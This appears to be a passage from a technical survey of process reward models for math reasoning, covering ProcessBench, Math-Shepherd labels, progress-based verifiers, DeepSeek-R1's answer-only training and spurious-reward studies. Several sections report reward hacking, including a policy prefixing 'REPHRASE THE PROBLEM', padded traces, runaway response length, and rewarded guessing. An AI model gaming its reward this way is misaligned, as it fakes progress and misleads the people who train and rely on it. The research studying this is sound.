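In the table's best-of-8 column, the order of the last three rows is the reverse of their ProcessBench order, and all four PRMs did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The Math-Shepherd paper had likewise found that its labels beat PRM800K for choosing MATH solutions. It attributed this to its larger dataset and to PRM800K's solutions having come from GPT-4, a different model from the one under test.

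Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N selection is a biased test of a PRM because it counts only final answers. A PRM gets no credit for marking down a right answer with flawed reasoning, and it loses credit if it prefers a sound-looking solution with a wrong answer. A PRM that tolerates the flawed reasoning still gets credit for selecting the right answer. ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The public Math-Shepherd PRM found the wrong step in 14.7% of them, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

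Four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Under the minimum or product rule, the lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen. These PRMs were therefore often scoring the answer, much as an outcome reward model does.

Selection depends little on finding errors, as two 72-billion-parameter models from the Qwen team show most clearly. The team's outcome reward model scored 68.9% on best-of-8 selection and its best PRM scored 69.3%, but their F1 scores on ProcessBench were 38.9 and 78.3. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* later compared ten PRMs trained in very different ways, one of them without any labels, and their best-of-8 averages all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. The paper concludes that skill at locating errors is an incomplete proxy for usefulness, which is nearly the opposite of the Qwen team's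 lesson but compatible with it. Developers can use a score that predicts success if they only want the right answer from a set of candidates, but they need the kind of evidence ProcessBench provides to know whether a particular step is sound.

The distinction between value and correctness also affects how step scores should be combined. Multiplying them makes some sense if each score is the probability that its own step is correct, but if each score already predicts the final outcome, multiplying counts the same risk repeatedly. This is how the correct five-step solution got a product of 0.08 despite a last score of 1.00. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on completions, and the product or minimum for other PRMs.

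The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Qwen audit reports better results with the last score for PRMs trained on completions, yet its appendix shows no such gain for three public PRMs that follow Math-Shepherd's method. The Math-Shepherd PRM itself averaged 64.1% with the last score, 64.2% with the product and 64.5% with the minimum.

### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

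As a remedy, the Qwen team kept a solution for training only if the completions and the judge both placed the first error at the same point. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all 860,000 judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the completion labels.

Hard and soft labels gave similar results on unfiltered data because noise obscured the difference, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues reason that a step is either correct or not, so giving a correct step a label of 0.4 blurs the distinction the PRM has to learn.

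They also tried stricter versions of the hard label, which required more of the eight completions to succeed before a step counted as correct. Performance fell as the threshold rose, so the most lenient rule, which required only one success, worked best. A stricter rule catches more mistakes that a completer can repair, but it also marks more correct steps in hard problems as wrong. The second effect seems to have mattered more in this data.

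The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on 1.5 million filtered solutions, reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. The much larger judge model that helped filter its data scored 61.2. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. It had no special training as a PRM, but it could work through each solution at length before responding.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a Qwen PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result among the models compared. The paper attributes this to the Qwen PRM's large-scale step supervision, and reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels.

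The filter still needs a capable judge and eight completions for every step. It also removes the solutions the two methods disagree on, and these probably include many of the subtle errors a PRM most needs to learn.

### Learning where errors are from final answers

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM to find errors without using completions or step labels. The method treats a trace as wrong if any step is wrong. For each partial trace, the PRM predicts pₜ, the probability that the first t steps contain an error. A formula combines these predictions into one prediction for the whole trace, and training compares that prediction with whether the final answer was wrong.

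This is a multiple instance learning problem, in which only a group of items has a label and the model must infer which items are responsible for it. A medical scan labelled "tumour" without the tumour's location poses the same problem.

When the researchers pooled the predictions by taking the largest pₜ, since one error is enough to make the trace wrong, the PRM turned into an outcome model. On 1,024 traces with wrong answers, its predictions stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. Each partial trace contains all the earlier ones, so the last one contains everything needed to predict the outcome. If a four-step trace fails because of an error in step 2, the predictions 0, 0, 0 and 1 still have a maximum of 1, which is a perfect score, so the training signal doesn't reward the PRM for locating the error.

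The paper instead uses a weighted average that favours high predictions:

P = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

P is the pooled prediction, and α is a temperature that controls how strongly the weights favour the highest pₜ. P approaches the maximum as α approaches zero, and the plain average as α grows.

In between, every partial trace keeps some weight. With α = 1, the predictions 0, 0, 0 and 1 give a P of 0.48, so the PRM is still penalized on the failed trace. Raising the prediction for step 3 to 1 lifts P to 0.73. The PRM could also raise all four predictions to 1, but it would then do badly on correct traces. Many failed traces begin with the same kinds of sound steps as correct ones, and the PRM would be treating those steps as errors.

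The researchers prove a version of this argument. If sound partial traces are not too overrepresented in failed solutions, then for a small enough α the expected loss is lowest when the PRM labels every partial trace correctly. In practice α cannot be too small, because almost all the weight would then go to one partial trace and the PRM would learn very little from the others.

One test case in the paper asks for the smallest possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The solution's third step chooses 7, 2, 2 and 3, which are not distinct. The PRM's error predictions for the four steps were 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94, so it located the mistake. With α = 1, these predictions pool to 0.65, compared with a plain average of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.94.

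The table compares F1 scores on ProcessBench for PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first three used the same set of Math-Shepherd solutions. PQM learns to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error is. The last row comes from the Qwen audit.

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion labels | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
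| Completion labels, ranked (PQM) | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Final answers, weighted pooling | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Discarding Math-Shepherd's step labels and keeping only the final answers improved the average by more than 12 points, which is strong evidence that those labels were a poor guide to where errors are. The lead over PQM is small, though, and PQM did better on both olympiad-level sets. The researchers also chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which may slightly inflate the score on that part. When choosing among finished solutions, the new PRM again had only a small advantage, averaging 55.2% against 53.8% for the PRM trained on completion labels.

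Human step labels remain well ahead. In another experiment, the researchers trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K using only labels for whether each trace contained an error. Its F1 of 64.3 was close to that of the same model trained on every step label. Evidently, a PRM can learn to locate errors from reliable labels for whole traces. But these labels came from people who had read the steps, and final answers are less reliable. For example, the solution about the product of 84 contains a faulty step but reaches the correct answer, 14, because the valid choice of 3, 4 and 7 has the same sum. If it had been labeled "no error" based on its answer, training on it would have pushed the PRM to lower its error prediction for the faulty step.

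The researchers tested this weakness by replacing 20% of the correct traces with flawed ones still labelled correct, and F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. In ProcessBench, however, more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer contain an error. The method also assumes that no later step repairs a mistake. The researchers suggest deleting retracted steps from traces that backtrack before scoring the rest, but they report no experiment on this.

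## Scoring a step by the progress it makes: process advantage verifiers

Math-Shepherd's labels measure how promising a partial trace is, which depends on every step so far. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that the reward for a step should instead be its advantage, the change it makes in the chance of a right answer, which they call progress. In their view, step rewards exist to raise final accuracy, and they reject rewarding steps for correctness because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer.

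### Credit carried over from earlier steps

The value after a step includes credit for the steps before it. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few. In their example, the search starts with two partial solutions, A and B, considers three next steps for each, and keeps two of the six results.

| Continues from | Value before | Value after | Progress |
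|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Ranking by value keeps the steps in the first two rows. One of those steps made success less likely, and the search drops B even though B's best step made the most progress. If the score is the value plus α times the progress, B's best step scores higher than A's second-best when α is above 0.2.

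Value is still a valid measure for search, since the partial solution at 0.55 is more likely to succeed than the one at 0.50. The reason to keep B is variety, because two continuations of A may fail for the same reason. When every candidate continues from the same partial trace, value and progress rank them identically.

The carried-over credit did more damage in training. Setlur and colleagues added a strong model's value, rather than its progress, to the outcome reward, and the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The strong model could solve the problem both before and after this step, so the step had a high value even though it made no progress. Correct answers would have earned more reward, but the policy got stuck. The same happened in other training runs.

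The five-step trace about x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0 shows how padding raises a reward that sums the values after each step. Those values add up to 3.35. Ten more restatements at the start, each leaving the value at 0.40, would raise the sum to 7.35 but leave the total progress at 0.60.

### Why progress adds up to the outcome

The total stays put because the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the original five-step trace. For any trace of T steps:

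A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T = [V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_T₋₁)] = V(s_T) − V(s₀)

The value of a finished trace is its outcome reward, 1 or 0, and every attempt at the problem has the same starting value. Total progress therefore ranks attempts in the same order as the outcome reward.

This is a case of potential-based reward shaping, a much older idea in reinforcement learning. Designers often add small rewards along the way to guide a learner, and these can backfire. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the subject, gives the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, which ended up riding in circles. It earned a reward for moving towards the goal and paid nothing for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such bugs to the form of the added reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* they proved that a designer can choose any function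 Φ of the state, called a potential, and safely add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and it equals 1 in the examples here. The best policies stay the best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward for transitions can change which policies are best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

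The proof uses the same cancellation. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it, a trajectory's total reward G becomes

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where the superscript T is the number of steps. The policy has no influence on the starting potential. It could influence the final one, so for tasks that end, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) requires the final potential to be zero and the discount in the shaping term to match the one applied to the rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a useful clarification about loops. Single moves around a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total by going round again.

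If the potential in the five-step trace is the success rate, set to zero at the end, the first four steps receive rewards of 0, +0.40, −0.50 and +0.55. The last step receives 0 − 0.85 from shaping and 1 for the right answer, for a total of +0.15. These rewards equal the steps' advantages, so rewarding progress under the policy's own values is the same as adding shaping to the outcome reward.

The condition on the final potential is easy to break. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score of the reasoning so far as its potential, with a score of zero for the bare question. The intermediate scores cancel when the step rewards are added up, leaving only the score of the finished response, so the intermediate steps don't need to be scored. But that final score varies between responses, so the cancellation alone doesn't guarantee that the best response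 stays the best.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) also favor scoring progress over value. They prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while using values as the reward can lead to worse policies. They also prove that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant steps well enough. They suspect that any gap seen in practice between the two methods comes from the algorithms.

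### Measuring progress under a second policy

If progress under the policy's own values adds up to the outcome, rewarding it gives the policy no new information about which steps to prefer. Setlur and colleagues point out that the resulting update is the same as with outcome rewards alone. VinePPO's gains are consistent with this, because its better advantage estimates made the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

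A policy's own values are also uninformative on the problems it most needs to learn. If it almost never succeeds, its value is near zero after good steps and bad ones alike. The proposed remedy is to measure progress under a separate model, the prover policy. Writing π for the policy in training (the base policy) and μ for the prover, the combined reward for step t is

Vπ(sₜ) + α · [Vμ(sₜ) − Vμ(sₜ₋₁)]

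The first term is the base policy's own chance of success, which the outcome reward equals on average. The second is progress under the prover, weighted by α. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a model trained to predict this progress from the text, so there is no need to sample completions from the prover for each new step.

The prover's progress also adds up to the outcome minus a constant, because a finished trace is right or wrong whichever model scores it. The prover affects training only because the update credits each step with its own change in value and ignores the changes that follow. Suppose the base policy makes a good substitution, then makes an error, then gives a wrong answer, and these steps take the prover's value from 0.30 to 0.70, then 0.10, then 0. The outcome reward treats all three steps as parts of a failure. The prover's term gives them +0.40, −0.60 and −0.10, so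 training can favour the substitution even though the attempt failed.

If each step instead received all the progress from that point on, the substitution would get 0 − 0.30, the outcome minus the prover's value before the step. That value is the same whichever step the policy picks, so the prover would no longer help it choose. Crediting each step with only its immediate progress makes the prover useful, but it also takes the method outside the 1999 guarantee, which concerns total rewards. A badly chosen prover can therefore lead the policy to learn the wrong steps.

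### What makes a good prover

A very strong prover recovers from any step and a very weak one fails after every step. Either way its value hardly moves, and its progress scores are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues get provers of intermediate strength by giving the base policy several tries. A best-of-K prover samples K completions and succeeds if any of them is right, so its value follows the same formula as the chance of a good hard label:

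1 − (1 − Vπ)^K

The right K depends on the problem. The table shows the progress that three such provers would assign to a useful step on a hard problem and on an easier one.

| Change in the base policy's value | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| From 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

More tries magnify the progress on the hard problem and erase it on the easier one.

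The paper's main theorem puts two conditions on a prover. It gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the base policy:

improvement ≥ c · ( average of Var[Aμ] + average of Aμ · Aπ )

Here c is a positive number that grows with the learning rate, and Aμ and Aπ are a step's advantages under the prover and the base policy. The first term, distinguishability, measures how much the prover's advantages vary across the steps the base policy might write next. The second, alignment, is high when the same steps have high advantages under both policies. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if its advantages separate the base policy's steps well without conflicting too much with the base policy's own advantages. A complementary prover can be weaker than the base policy.

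Alignment looks more important in a direct calculation for a single choice than it does in the bound. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to write either of two steps, with advantages of +0.05 and −0.05. For a small update with α = 1, the gain from changing this choice is proportional to the average of Aπ(Aπ + Aμ). Without a prover, this average is 0.0025. A prover that scores the steps +0.30 and −0.30 raises it to 0.0175, seven times as much. A prover with the opposite scores has the same spread but lowers the average to −0.0125, so the policy gets worse at this choice.

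The theorem assumes exact values and a policy that can adjust every choice independently. It also doesn't help to decide between value and progress, as the paper acknowledges, because in the idealised update they differ by the same amount for every candidate step. The case for progress therefore depends on what happens with limited search and noisy training.

A small experiment shows that a prover can be too weak or too strong to help. A policy had to produce a sequence containing a hidden string of five numbers, and earned a reward only for the whole string. With a suitable prover, it reached full accuracy in under 1,000 training iterations, compared with more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. The base policy started at a strength of 5 on the experiment's scale. Only provers between about 8 and 15 helped, because the progress scores from weaker and stronger ones were close to zero.

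### Gains in search and training

In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. They trained the verifiers on more than 300,000 partial traces for each base policy, with 20 completions per partial trace.

Beam search with the combined reward was 8–10% more accurate than having an outcome reward model pick from finished solutions. Estimates of the compute saved differ. The abstract gives 1.5 to 5 times, and the results section gives 5 to 10 times for matching the outcome model's accuracy with 128 solutions.

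The choice of prover affected results roughly as the theory predicts. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a best-of-4 prover did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 at every search size. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a prover based on the 9-billion-parameter model did better than one based on the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

In reinforcement learning, the combined reward raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Both results were more than 7% better than those from training on outcomes alone, and the smaller model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the iterations. The smallest model was the best prover for both. A fixed verifier kept helping even though the base policies surpassed their provers within a few updates.

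Policies trained with progress rewards also produced more varied solutions. Given 64 or more attempts at a problem, the small model was less likely to solve it at least once after outcome-only training than before reinforcement learning. Training with progress rewards avoided this decline. Combined with beam search, the model trained with progress rewards also solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. This fits the explanation that the model retains useful steps from failed attempts and can try them again, although the experiments don't isolate that mechanism. They also don't show how to choose a new prover as the base policy changes.

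### Credit only for new highs

Progress scores can be negative. Dropping the negative ones to avoid discouraging exploration would recreate the bicycle problem. The table applies three rules to the five-step trace.

| Step | Value after | Progress | Gains only | New highs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Substitution | 0.80 | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3. Arithmetic slip | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
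| 4. Check | 0.85 | +0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5. Answer | 1.00 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

Rewarding only gains gives this trace 1.10, while a trace that went straight from 0.80 to the answer would receive 0.60. A model could therefore increase its reward by making mistakes and repairing them. The rule in the last column rewards a step only for raising the value above its previous maximum. The total is then the highest value reached minus the starting value, so repeated slips and repairs add nothing. The drawback is that the slip is not penalized and the check that rescued the solution gets almost no credit.

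Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use this rule in a method called SWAP, which trains models to reason more briefly. In place of a success rate, they use the model's confidence in the known answer. After each chunk of about 350 tokens, they compute ℓₖ, the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of the right answer. The reward for chunk k is

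Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − highest earlier ℓ)

This requires no sampled completions. SWAP also penalizes responses longer than the median correct response to the same problem, and most of the penalty falls on the chunks that raised confidence least. The step rewards count only when the final answer is right.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, SWAP cut the average length over six benchmarks from 9,988 tokens to 4,367 and raised accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. Step rewards alone lowered accuracy to 40.9%. Spreading the same penalty evenly over the chunks gave 46.3% accuracy and 5,499 tokens, so aiming the penalty at low-gain chunks mainly shortened the output. Much of the accuracy gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. On a 14-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO reached 77.4% and SWAP 77.6%, though SWAP used 38% fewer tokens.

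Li and colleagues also checked whether high-scoring steps matter more than low-scoring ones. When they deleted a high-scoring step from a correct trace and let the model continue, accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points. Deleting a low-scoring step of similar length and position lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

*SHAPE* (2026) also builds length into a progress reward, using a discount factor that depends on length. With a discount of 0.98, a step that leaves the potential unchanged at 0.80 receives 0.98 × 0.80 − 0.80 = −0.016, so the reward slightly penalizes padding. But a discount used only in the shaping term doesn't satisfy the matching condition, so the reward can change which solution is best. That may be intended if the aim is brevity.

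### Progress for a group of models

One objection to all these scores is that progress is relative to a model. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, respond by averaging over several solvers. They define the gain from a prefix (the opening part of a trace) as a solver's success rate with the prefix minus its success rate without it. They measured this with six small models, sampling eight continuations from each, and trained a Prefix Utility Model (PUM) to predict which of two prefixes has the higher average gain.

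Every training pair compares two prefixes for the same problem, so the success rate without a prefix, which is subtracted from both scores, cancels out. The subtraction therefore matters less here than one might expect from the name "advantage". The training target differs from an ordinary value mainly because it is averaged over solvers.

A prefix's usefulness is partly shared across models and partly specific to each. Zhou and colleagues found that average gains followed similar curves for all the solvers as traces progressed, but gains from individual prefixes were only moderately consistent across solvers. Giving more weight to the weaker solvers produced a better scorer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while giving more weight to the stronger ones did so for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

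The table gives results for beam search with 100 samples on 500 MATH problems, and for reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter model. PQM learns to rank steps by value. The conditional reward model scores a step given the steps before it and ties that score to the final outcome.

| Scorer | Search, Qwen 3B | Search, Llama 8B | Training, with outcome reward | Training, step rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
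| PRM (correctness labels) | 69.2% | 23.0% | 53.6% | 47.9% |
| PQM | 66.0% | 53.0% | 49.2% | 48.8% |
| Conditional reward model | 74.6% | 65.6% | not tested | not tested |
| PUM | 78.0% | 73.6% | 58.1% | 57.2% |

Training with the PRM or PQM did worse than plain GRPO, which reached 55.2%. With step rewards alone, both led the policy to write longer and longer responses that earned high rewards while accuracy collapsed. PUM rewarded the change in predicted usefulness from one segment to the next, and training with it stayed stable.

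These results favour scoring progress, but the PRM was a weak baseline. It was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, which the Qwen audit found to be a poor guide to errors. Using a PRM trained on human labels would have made the comparison between correctness and usefulness fairer.

### Lucky guesses

A second objection is that a lucky guess can receive a high progress score, and averaging over solvers doesn't fix this. If the five-step solver had written "the sum is probably 5" straight after reading the problem, nearly any model could have copied the answer. The value would have risen from 0.40 to almost 1, so the guess would have received a score of about +0.60 with no reasoning behind it. Zhou and colleagues cut the final answer off their prefixes so that PUM cannot read it, but this doesn't remove a guess made earlier in the trace.

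One reply is that training averages over many attempts. If a guess is right with probability p, and the policy would otherwise succeed with probability V, the average progress from guessing is p − V. A guess that is right 10% of the time scores −0.30 on average when V is 0.40, so training discourages it. On a problem where V is 0.01, the same guess scores +0.09, so training encourages it. Averaging therefore fails to discourage guessing on hard problems where the answer is easy to guess, for example because it is a small whole number or a multiple-choice option.

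The other reply is to accept the consequence. Setlur and colleagues want step rewards to increase the number of right answers, and by that standard guessing is sensible when the policy has no better option. This is reasonable if only the answer will be used. If people or programs also rely on the steps, a progress reward needs a separate check that the steps are valid.

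## Scoring only the answer: DeepSeek-R1

Setlur and colleagues wanted a better score for each step, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose not to score steps for correctness or progress when it trained R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September. They hypothesised that human ideas of good reasoning might limit what a model can discover. Solutions written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model may need, so a model that imitates them may not learn to check or rethink its work. A step reward based on what human labellers approve of could have the same effect.

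### Training on answers

The cleanest test of this idea is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. It wrote 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compared their rewards. The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), defines the reward as a sum of two parts with equal weight:

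Reward = accuracy + format

The reward had two parts, accuracy and format, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code on test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between start and end tags.

Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting, and its traces became much longer. According to the paper's supplement, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 updates. The team presents this as reasoning behaviour that emerged without anyone teaching it, but it also doubled the maximum response length after 8,200 updates, which may have contributed.

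The method also needs a capable starting model. The team first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which didn't improve meaningfully on AIME and became repetitive as their responses got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. An answer reward can only reinforce solutions that a model sometimes finds, the limitation that Setlur and colleagues address with provers. DeepSeek-V3-Base had an advantage because its training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

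Scoring only the answer also requires a reliable way to check it. The team found that rules worked well, as did a language model comparing a short answer with a known correct one. The team had no equally reliable check for open-ended writing.

### Three reasons for dropping PRMs

DeepSeek did try PRMs early in the project, and the supplement gives three reasons for abandoning them:

1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
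2. It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and labelling by hand doesn't scale.
3. A model that scores steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the training process.

Defining steps is less of a problem in mathematics, where line breaks at least give usable units, than in an essay or a legal argument. The Qwen audit, which came out in the same month as R1, is good evidence that steps are hard to judge, because it showed how poorly completion labels locate errors.

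The claim that reward hacking is inevitable is too strong. Gao and colleagues stabilized training by rewarding differences between adjacent scores, and Setlur and colleagues' verifiers kept helping after the policy had surpassed its prover. However, those experiments used much smaller models, and a long training run gives a policy more chances to exploit a scorer's weaknesses.

The supplement gives no figures for the PRM runs. The reward hacking it does document involved a reward model trained on preferences between whole responses. That model's scores rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage.

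The team's overall conclusion is more moderate than its third reason. It found PRMs good at reranking finished responses and guiding search, but thought they added too little in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It also cautioned that its failures don't rule out using PRMs to produce effective reasoning models.

Another argument in the supplement applies to scores for value and progress. PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, usually trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partial response. The team argues that this gets harder as traces get longer, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. In the five-step trace, scoring only up to the slip in step 3 would require predicting how likely the policy was to catch it. GRPO doesn't need this prediction because it compares finished attempts.

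R1 shows that a large model can learn to reason well without step rewards, but not that step rewards would have made it worse. Showing that would take two training runs that differ only in the reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) points out that recent studies of training with checkable rewards almost exclusively reward the final answer, and calls the effect of adding step rewards an open question.

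### A reward for the reader's benefit

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, trained it on thousands of examples in a more conversational style, and then added a language reward during reinforcement learning:

Language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

This reward scores the text of the reasoning, but only for its language, which doesn't affect whether a step is valid. A substitution, for example, is equally correct in either language. DeepSeek uses the reward to make the trace easier for people to read.

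The language reward is added to the others, and its influence depends on the problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1. A right answer with 80% of its words in the target language then gets 1.80, while a wrong answer entirely in that language gets 1.00, so accuracy matters more. But if every attempt at an easy problem is right, the language reward alone decides which attempts training favours. If half the attempts have a language score of 0.98 and half have 1.00, GRPO's rescaling turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and +1.

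To measure how the language reward affected performance, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language mixing increased during training without the reward but stayed low and stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance, a loss the team accepted for the sake of readability. Rewarding language consistency, which is irrelevant to whether the reasoning is valid, therefore still had a small effect on performance.

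R1's training also used reward models for general questions. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but the safety model scored the reasoning as well. "Answer-only" therefore describes R1-Zero better than R1.

Leaving reasoning text unscored also has a safety benefit. If training rewards a model for its reasoning text, that text may stop being good evidence of how the model reached its answer.

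### Learning to judge steps from answers

Training on answers may still teach a model to recognise sound steps, as it did for Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model on simple problems. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 83.5, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, reached 83.7. The best PRM they tested, which has 72 billion parameters, reached 78.3.

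This comparison can't isolate the effect of training on answers, because R1 is also much larger than the PRM, learned partly from supervised examples, and can reason at length before giving a verdict. A separate experiment in the same study gives better evidence. Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems with answer rewards and tested it during training. Its accuracy and its ability to find errors improved together. On GSM8K and MATH, the latter rose sharply within the first 80 updates, ahead of accuracy. Some of this early rise may only reflect the base model learning to follow instructions and state its verdict in the right format. A second run that rewarded only the format could have tested this.

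The models also judged solutions better when they could solve the problem themselves. R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly for problems it could solve and 69% for problems it couldn't. Difficulty probably explains part of this gap, because problems that are hard to solve also tend to be hard to judge.

The 72-billion-parameter PRM was generally no better than majority voting at choosing among solutions by R1 and QwQ-32B. Letting each model score its own solutions worked slightly better. With 32 samples per problem, QwQ-32B reached 90.0% on AIME 2024 this way and 86.7% with majority voting, a difference of one problem out of 30.

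On some hard problems, the models were very poor at judging their own work. For one Chinese olympiad problem, QwQ-32B judged 55 of its 64 solutions correct, but only two of those were. R1 judged 39 of its own correct, and ten of those were. A policy trained on its own judgments would mostly reinforce mistakes on problems like this one. Feng and colleagues' results weaken the case for training a separate PRM, but they don't remove the need for known answers.

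### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's improvement after training comes from what the reward measured. They replaced the reward and kept the rest of the training the same. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, before this training.

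| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | Matching the most common of 64 earlier answers by the model | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer that was incorrect | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding right answers. Such spurious rewards mostly failed on other model families. OLMo2 models improved significantly only when right answers were rewarded, and Llama models usually stayed the same or got worse with spurious rewards.

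Shao and colleagues attribute part of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the solutions with code and 28.0% of those without. Spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. Averaged across the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

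The researchers also induced the habit directly by making the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers gave the format reward only to solutions without Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. But under the same restriction, the wrong-answer reward still improved its accuracy on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

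It is harder to explain why rewards assigned by coin flip should strengthen any habit. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so about half the attempts get a negative score. Even if most of the rewarded attempts were right, most of the penalized ones would be too, so the positive and negative updates should cancel on average.

Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to clipping, which limits how far GRPO moves the policy in response to one batch of attempts. Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Positive scores stop having an effect once this ratio rises above 1 + ε, and negative scores stop having one once it falls below 1 − ε. Random updates still cancel between these limits. Below the lower limit, only positive updates remain, and they push the token's probability back up. Above the upper limit, only negative updates remain, and they push it back down.

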